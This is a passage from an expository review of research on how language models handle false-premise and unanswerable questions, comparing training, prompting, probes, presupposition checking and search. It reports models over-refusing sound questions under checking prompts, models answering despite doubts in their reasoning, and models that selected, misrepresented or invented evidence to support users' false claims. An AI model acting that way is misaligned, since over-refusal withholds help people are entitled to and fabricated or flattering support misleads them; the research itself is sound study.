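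Shi and his colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty, since training on maths also changed the models' replies to SelfAware. But the researchers used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all their answerable test questions were about maths or science. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like a solvable maths problem would also do well on these tests.

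The reward also required the exact words "I don't know", so a reply that explained which number was missing but didn't use those words received no reward. This training therefore teaches models to abstain, whereas a good reply to the Channel question needs to reject the premise.

### Noticing a missing number and answering anyway

Reasoning traces can show whether a model wrote down what was wrong with a question before answering it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with maths problems that lacked necessary information. These problems contain no false statement, so they are unanswerable rather than strictly impossible. The largest set consisted of 582 GSM8K problems, each with one number removed.

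| Model | Average tokens, complete problem | Average tokens, number missing | Declined when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Qwen 32B) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

When a question was missing a number, the two non-reasoning models at the top wrote slightly less and declined to answer almost half the time. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, yet all except o1 declined less often.

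In one problem, Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and DeepSeek-R1 had to find its original price. It soon wrote that "with the information given here, there's no way to calculate the original price". More than twenty paragraphs later, it assumed a discount of 25 per cent and answered $26. It may not have picked that discount at random, because GSM8K is public and its training data could have included the complete problem.

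Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each reasoning trace, paragraph by paragraph, for doubts about whether the problem could be solved. GPT-4o found such doubts in 95.5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's traces, with the first appearing on average by about the second paragraph. DeepSeek-R1 declined only 16.5 per cent of the problems, so it answered at least 79 per cent of them despite doubts in its trace.

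Fan and colleagues' finding that models express doubts about incomplete problems is some of the clearest evidence that models can notice a fault and answer anyway. But expressing doubt doesn't necessarily mean a model has detected a fault, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often the same check found doubts about complete problems. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning traces as abstentions, they caught more of the unanswerable questions but also flagged more of the answerable ones, especially with s1.1. Its developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

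Still, the missing number changed DeepSeek-R1's traces. Words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared about 45 times per trace, compared with 4 times for complete problems, even though the traces were less than three times as long. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) is about the same gap.

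Fan and colleagues suspect that developers put too little pressure on models to keep their reasoning short, and that other models learn to reason at length by imitation. They fine-tuned an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to formulas with undefined variables. The Qwen model then wrote longer replies to school maths problems and declined fewer of those with a missing number. If their explanation is right, rewarding shorter reasoning should help models decline such problems, as the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports.

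### Switching the steps on and off

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (May 2026), Rose Sathyanathan, Kinshuk Vasisht and Danish Pruthi tested the effect of reasoning by running six models with it on and with it either off or at its lowest setting. They took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and wrote or collected requests that presupposed each claim at five strengths. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile, the neutral request asked the model to check the claim, while the strongest demanded a report confirming it.

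GPT-OSS 20B, which was also one of the six models, judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, and its verdicts closely matched human judges' verdicts on a sample. The table shows the percentage of the time each model disagreed with false claims, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Neutral question | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 → 78.8 | 15.5 → 29.6 |
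| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7 → 80.0 | 36.5 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2 → 78.9 | 46.5 → 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 → 79.2 | 54.3 → 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 → 84.7 | 57.2 → 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9 → 84.0 | 45.3 → 58.8 |

Reasoning helped every model with the demands, and it helped all but Gemini 2.5 Flash more with the demands than with the neutral questions. This fits the idea that models go along with a presupposition partly because they start answering before checking it. But even with reasoning on, the models failed to reject 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims, averaged over the five strengths.

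Some of the improvement was just a greater tendency to disagree. When Qwen 3 8B reasoned before answering, it rejected 12.5 percentage points more of the false claims, but its accuracy on true claims fell by 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim.

These results are compatible with *AbstentionBench* because all six models are trained to reason, and switching off their reasoning steps doesn't undo that training. Reasoning training could make a model less likely to object to an impossible question, and writing out its steps could partly reverse that effect.

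Sathyanathan and her colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim after reasoning. The model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning trace in 57 per cent of these cases. In 43 per cent it selected or misrepresented evidence to support the claim, and in about 12 per cent it invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or report. The researchers read only failures, so the sample doesn't show how often a doubt in the trace leads a model to correct the user.

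### Which questions benefit from reasoning

Reasoning should help most when the fault in a question shows up only after some work. Du and Hu's probe did poorly on cot(−540°), where nothing in the question looks wrong, but a model that writes out cosine over sine will reach a division by zero. Results on Fan and colleagues' hardest problems, 58 from competition maths, offer some support, as o1 declined to answer 30.8 per cent and GPT-4o 15.4 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 declined only 3.8 per cent, so writing out the steps isn't enough if training has taught a model to finish with an answer.

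False premises that contradict a well-known fact are a middle case. Reasoning steps give a model a chance to recall the fact and compare it with the question. In the 2026 study, this produced real but mostly modest gains. If the model doesn't have the fact, extra steps can't supply it. A long reasoning trace about an invented person such as Michael Batkin might only produce more reasons to believe he exists, though none of these studies tested that separately.

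Extra reasoning steps help little when a problem has an obvious gap. A model can't work out the discount on Kyle's book if the problem doesn't give it, and the ordinary models often declined that kind of problem in about 200 tokens. Performance on these problems depends on whether training ever rewarded the model for stopping.

The models in these experiments date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. In one later result on BullshitBench, the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro objected less often than GPT-5.5, which gives little reason to expect that more computation alone will solve the problem.

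The Channel question needs only one step of reasoning, asking whether anyone can walk on the sea. A model trained only on solvable problems might take that step and then keep reasoning until it found a version of the question that has an answer, such as a walk through the tunnel.

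## Whether models can reject bad questions without rejecting good ones

### Two precedents

Programmers dealt with false premises decades before chatbots. Around 1980 S. Jerrold Kaplan, who had studied the problem at the University of Pennsylvania, developed CO-OP, a program that took questions in English and looked up the answers in a database. Suppose a user asks which students failed a course last spring. If the university didn't run the course that spring, a simple program finds no students and replies "none", which suggests that everyone passed. Kaplan wanted the reply to say that the course hadn't run.

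CO-OP treated a question as a set of linked conditions. When a search for all of them found nothing, the program searched for smaller combinations and reported the smallest one that also had no matches. For example, if a user asks a database of Channel crossings which Germans crossed on foot, the full search finds nobody. A search for crossings by Germans finds Wandratsch, but a search for crossings on foot finds none, so the program replies that the database has no crossings on foot.

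A chatbot can't simply copy this design. An empty search was a sign to CO-OP that something might be wrong with the question, whereas a language model can always produce a next token. CO-OP could also treat its database as complete, so it could conclude that a course missing from the records didn't exist. This is called the closed-world assumption, and it fails for a language model because many true things are missing from what the model has learned or can look up.

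Google faced the problem on a larger scale in its search engine, which shows some answers in a box above the ordinary results. A search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln had produced a box with the date of Lincoln's real assassination. In August 2022 Google announced that it had trained its systems to detect such false premises, and that boxes now appeared for them 40 per cent less often. The search engine abstained by withholding the box, but did not tell users that the premise was false. Wrongly withholding a box did little harm because the user still had the ordinary results, whereas a chatbot that wrongly rejects a question may leave the user with nothing.

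### Training on false-premise questions

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune a model on questions it should object to. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned MACAW on FalseQA, and the model learned to object to ordinary questions as well. It labelled 12.6 per cent of a set of school science questions as tricky after the full training, and 23.9 per cent after training on only 256 pairs.

Data replay, which mixes batches of ordinary science questions into the training, reduced false alarms on such questions from 12.6 to 1.4 per cent, while the share of false premises caught fell only from 88.8 to 85.6 per cent. Answers to ordinary questions still got somewhat worse. MACAW scored 54.5 out of 100 for overlap with reference answers before training on FalseQA, 32.2 after training without replay, and 48.6 after training with it.

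School science questions are easy to tell from questions such as "How far can a fish walk on the street?" FalseQA's sound questions are a harder test because they differ from the faulty ones by only a few words. The published precision and recall imply that MACAW still objected to about 12 per cent of the sound questions after replay.

Wang and colleagues applied the same recipe to a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had Gemini 3 Flash grade each reply from 1 to 5. On a faulty question, a 4 or 5 means the reply clearly stated that the premise was false. On a sound question, a 5 means the reply simply answered it, and a 1 means the reply wrongly rejected it.

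On Cancer-Myth, a set of physician-checked questions about cancer, the fine-tuned model clearly corrected 89 per cent of the false premises but also rejected every sound question. The training data may explain this. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its sound questions, so the researchers took the sound examples from school science. A model could therefore have done well in training by rejecting every question about cancer.

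Fine-tuning didn't help on the Reddit questions in CREPE, where the sound and faulty examples came from the same forum. The model clearly corrected 24 per cent of the false premises before fine-tuning and 19 per cent after it. Many of these premises are misconceptions that take some knowledge to spot, and a few thousand examples of the desired behaviour may not supply that knowledge.

### Telling the model to check

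Prompting a model takes less work than training it. Wagner tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE, using two prompts for each question. The standard prompt asked for an answer. The other told the model that if the question contained a false assumption, it should briefly point out what was wrong "instead of answering".

With the standard prompt, Llama explicitly contested none of the false premises. With the checking prompt, it contested 74 per cent of them, but also 57 per cent of the sound questions. It told one user that Neosporin is not an antibiotic, though the ointment contains antibiotics. A false challenge can therefore leave the user with a new false belief as well as without an answer.

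How much this matters depends on how often real users ask questions with false premises. Wang and colleagues estimated a rate of about 13 per cent from 100 questions in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. With a sample that small, the true figure for WildChat could plausibly be between 8 and 21 per cent. They also cite earlier estimates of 21 per cent for one set of natural questions and 25 per cent for CREPE. The rate may be higher for questions about medicine or law, because people know less about those subjects.

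Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, of which 130 have a false premise and 870 are sound. If it behaves as Llama did with the checking prompt, it will make

correct challenges: 0.74 × 130 ≈ 96

false challenges: 0.57 × 870 ≈ 496

Only about one challenge in six would be justified. This illustration combines figures from a study of general conversations with ChatGPT and a study of a small model's replies to Reddit questions, so it shows the rough scale and is not a prediction. But at Llama's rates of challenge, false challenges would outnumber correct ones until about 44 per cent of all questions had a false premise.

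Wagner also tried using a probe to choose which questions to check. The probe scored each question from Llama's hidden state, and the software used the checking prompt only for the 35 per cent with the most suspect scores. For comparison, he used the prompt on the same share of questions chosen at random. The table adds the results each policy would give on the 1,000 questions above.

| Policy | False premises contested | Sound questions contested | Correct challenges per 1,000 | False challenges per 1,000 |
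|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | 74% | 57% | 96 | 496 |
| Check at random | 26% | 20% | 34 | 174 |
| Check when the probe is suspicious | 42% | 14% | 55 | 122 |

The probe made both models better at telling false premises from sound questions. Llama's d′, which measures discrimination separately from a general readiness to object, was 0.47 with the checking prompt alone and 0.88 with the probe. With the prompt alone, Qwen2.5-7B could not tell the two apart, contesting 76 per cent of the false premises and 78 per cent of the sound questions. With the probe, it contested 41 per cent of the false premises and 16 per cent of the sound questions.

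Wagner writes that the probe "roughly triples challenge precision", which overstates the gain. In his balanced sample, 56 per cent of Llama's challenges were correct without the probe and 75 per cent with it. The ratio of correct to false challenges rose from 1.3 to 3.0, also less than triple. In the illustration, where sound questions are far more common, more than two-thirds of the challenges would be false even with the probe. The probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, so only a company that runs the model could use it.

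A model can also object to a false premise without correcting it accurately. Wagner used a second model to check whether Llama's objections agreed with the corrections that CREPE's annotators had written. It confirmed only 53 per cent of the explicit objections. Some of the rest were confabulations, and others were probably correct but worded differently. If only the confirmed objections count, the number of correct challenges falls from 96 to about 51.

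### Checking each presupposition

A more elaborate remedy starts by having the model list a question's assumptions, such as that people can walk across the Channel. The model or a separate program then checks whether each one is true. Finally, the model is prompted to correct any false assumptions, or to answer as usual if there are none.

There was good reason to expect that listing a question's presuppositions would work. In Davide and Collovà's experiment, Minerva accepted most falsehoods that a question presupposed but few of those it had to assess directly. They conclude that a model's ability to correct a falsehood protects users only when somebody asks about that falsehood. Listing the presuppositions makes the model check them even when the user doesn't ask about them.

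The method catches more false premises, but Wang and colleagues found that it also wrongly rejects many sound questions. To find out which step was at fault, they skipped the first step and gave the models statements already known to describe correctly what each question assumed. Any remaining errors had to come from the fact-checking. The table shows part of the results for Syn-QA², a set of artificial questions such as when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. "Four passages" means the four most relevant passages from the Wikipedia pages of the people or things in the question.

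| Fact-checker | Evidence supplied | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Four passages | 95% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | All passages | 99% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Four passages | 95% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Web search | 94% | 76% |

All of these checkers seem excellent when judged only on false presuppositions. Llama with all the passages rejected 99 per cent of them, but it also rejected 87 per cent of the true ones, so its rejection is very weak evidence that a presupposition is false. Cancer questions were even harder, and Gemini accepted just 31 per cent of the true presuppositions in Cancer-Myth, even with web search.

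Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers tend to reject whatever they can't verify. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied where it doesn't hold. If a Wikipedia page doesn't mention a person's children, for example, that doesn't show the person had none. But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Llama rejected more true presuppositions when given all the passages than when given four. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the extra passages were less relevant.

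The wording of the task seems to matter too. When Wagner asked models to rate whether a premise was false, they tended to call every question sound, but with his checking prompt they disputed more than half of the sound ones. If a model can barely distinguish false premises from true ones, the prompt determines whether it errs by accepting bad questions or by rejecting good ones.

Checking several presuppositions makes false rejections more likely, since one mistaken "false" is enough to reject the whole question. If the checker accepts each true presupposition with a probability of 0.76, as Gemini did with web search, and its errors are independent, a sound question with three presuppositions passes with a probability of

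0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.44

The loss would be smaller in practice because some presuppositions are too obvious for the checker to get wrong, and errors tend to cluster in the same questions. But a more thorough list of presuppositions still gives the checker more chances to reject a good question.

### Searching for evidence

Web search only slightly improved Gemini's fact-checking on Syn-QA², although it should help a model by letting it use published sources instead of relying on memory. Gemini accepted 76 per cent of the true presuppositions with search and 74 per cent without. A smaller model with less knowledge might gain more, but Wang and colleagues enabled web search only for Gemini.

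Search had a much larger effect on a method that first asks the model for a single yes or no on whether a question contains a false assumption, then has it write either a correction or an answer. Without evidence, Gemini clearly corrected 92 per cent of the false premises in Cancer-Myth but rejected nearly all the sound questions. With web search, it accepted 99 per cent of the sound questions but clearly corrected only 28 per cent of the false premises. Perhaps pages about a type of cancer made the questions look ordinary without contradicting their premises. Search made this method far better at telling sound questions from faulty ones, but Gemini did just as well when it answered directly, without the check or search.

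Search results can be incomplete or contradict each other. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle flawed documents. It started with 100 questions that the leading models in the study had all answered correctly from a passage, then used language models to introduce faults. These included a passage with two different figures for the same revenue and a question about a company's nonexistent "Mars division". Some changes were slight enough that a careful reader could still answer.

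GPT-4o refused all but 4.3 per cent of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it should have answered. It identified the right kind of fault only 54.1 per cent of the time. The best model in this test, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason 73 per cent of the time when it should have refused. Its score fell to 36.1 per cent on a second set of questions, which each came with several documents, as search tools typically return. The instructions gave every model a list of refusal codes, which may have encouraged refusals, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

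### The price across all questions

To compare the remedies, Wang and colleagues weighted the average scores by how common each kind of question is:

overall score = 0.13 × score on faulty questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

The next table applies this formula to their results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without outside evidence. Two of the methods use GEPA, a program that repeatedly tests a prompt on examples, has a language model comment on the failures, and uses the comments to revise the prompt. Wang and colleagues ran it once with only false-premise questions and once with both kinds. In the method that comments on the presuppositions, the model writes feedback on the question and a plan for answering it instead of a list of verdicts.

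| Method | Faulty questions | Sound questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| List presuppositions and check each | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| List presuppositions and comment on them | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Prompt tuned on faulty questions only | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Ask whether any assumption is false | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

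Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly, without any check, is best overall. On these figures, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question does just as well overall and corrects more false premises. On CREPE, however, the same approach scored about 4.6 overall, compared with 4.9 for answering directly, so including sound questions when tuning a prompt may not always be the best choice.

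The ranking also depends on giving equal weight to points lost on sound and faulty questions. Someone with cancer who acts on a false belief may be seriously harmed, while someone who gets an unnecessary objection can usually ask again. Commenting on the presuppositions would beat answering directly only if a point on a faulty question were worth about four times as much as a point on a sound one. That weighting might be reasonable in medicine, but it probably isn't for a homework or recipe chatbot.

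The scoring also favours direct answers. A reply to a sound question gets 5 points if it answers without challenging the premise, even if the answer is wrong. A model that never objects therefore gets full marks on sound questions. The paper's title refers to "general QA performance", but the scores for sound questions measure only whether the model accepts their premises.

The paper's results are more encouraging than its conclusion. The trade-off appears when one model uses different methods, but a better model can improve on both kinds of question at once. The table shows how three models responded to CREPE's questions when the prompt only asked for an answer.

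| Model | False premises clearly corrected | Sound questions left unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 100% |

Gemini corrected most of the false premises based on everyday misconceptions without being told to look for them, and hardly ever objected to a sound question. These results call for some caution because Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies, including its own. Wang and colleagues compared its grades with those of three graduate students and found them good enough to replace a human's, but they didn't report a separate check for whether it favoured its own replies. On Cancer-Myth, which covers medical misconceptions, Gemini clearly corrected only 29 per cent of the false premises.

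### What a useful rejection contains

Softer objections may not avoid the trade-off. If the model only hints at a problem and then answers anyway, a mistaken objection barely inconveniences the user, but the user may also overlook a correct one.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models phrase their objections in five languages. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements and had a simulated student or professor mention one, without asking whether it was true, while requesting search terms or papers to read. The results apply to impossible questions only by analogy, because the prompts contained false statements rather than false-premise questions.

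The models objected in 65.3 per cent of their replies. In 29.4 per cent of all replies they mixed the objection with agreement or praise, usually putting the agreement first. They also tended to object indirectly, with phrases such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Replies averaged almost 47 lines, of which the objection took up two or three.

The researchers then showed real replies to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. The participants rated a statement's accuracy before and after reading a reply. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers also asked them to pick search terms from the reply. Some replies refuted the statement explicitly. Others objected indirectly, agreed first and then objected indirectly, or only agreed.

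Among English and German speakers, only the explicit refutations reliably made people rate the false statements as less accurate. Even then, only 46.7 per cent of the English speakers' ratings and 43.8 per cent of the German speakers' were on the inaccurate side of the scale. After an indirect objection, the figure was below 29 per cent in both languages. Among Chinese speakers, only the replies that agreed first and then objected indirectly changed the ratings significantly. If the participants were spread evenly, each group had only about 25 people, so this contrast could be due to chance or to differences in education between the samples.

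For English and German at least, a rejection should therefore be explicit. Putting it in the first sentence is also sensible, although the study didn't compare the same objection in different positions. The reply should also give the correct fact, which is where many of Llama's objections went wrong, and then answer the closest question that makes sense. That answer gives the user some useful information even if the model has wrongly rejected a true premise.

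*Pushback in a Haystack* also tested whether starting each reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue would produce more objections, since a reply's first words influence the rest. This increased pushback, and for some models in English it raised the rate to the level they reached when asked directly whether the statement was true. It also reduced praise and indirect phrasing. But some of the added objections were to true statements, as with the other prompts that tell a model to be suspicious.

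### When playing along is right

A model that rejected every untrue premise would be frustrating to use. Someone who asks what time the sun goes down doesn't want to be told that the Earth is rotating. The premise is literally false, but the asker isn't mistaken about anything that matters to the answer. In Lewis's terms, the presupposition is worth accommodating.

Loose wording can also make a sound question look impossible. Someone who asks how long it took a man to walk across the Channel may be thinking of Haroun's journey through the Channel Tunnel. Replying that people can't walk on water would be correct but wouldn't help them. If two readings are plausible, the model should answer the sensible one and mention which it chose, or ask what the user meant, rather than reject the question because its most literal reading is impossible.

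In a hypothetical question, the user openly assumes a false premise, and the model should accept it and reason from it. For example, a user might ask how long it would take to cross the Channel if people could walk on the sea. The model can answer that the 21 miles would take 7 hours at 3 miles an hour. But the word "if" isn't a reliable sign of a hypothetical question. FalseQA includes the question of when to go "if I want to see the fog on Jupiter", which is phrased as a condition but assumes that the trip is possible.

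When a question is about fiction, a model has to check its premise against the relevant story rather than the real world. A model asked how Sherlock Holmes survived his struggle with Moriarty at the Reichenbach Falls doesn't need to point out that Holmes never existed. But questions about fiction can also have false premises. FalseQA includes a question about which villain fought Harry Potter in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, a series of novels in which he doesn't appear, and readers of either series would want the model to say so.

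Tests of false premises mostly ignore these distinctions. BullshitBench gives no points to a model that treats a nonsense question as a metaphor and answers it, even if a person might reasonably do the same. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset counts only rebuttals as correct, although a more creative reply, such as a rhetorical question, is sometimes appropriate. A model trained to maximise such scores could learn to interrupt jokes and stories to correct their premises.

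Some requests even call for the kind of answer ChatGPT gave Bordoloi. If a novelist asks for the record for walking across the Channel in a fictional world where people can do it, the novelist needs a name, a time and a date. ChatGPT's answer would only need a different name, because Christof Wandratsch is a real person.
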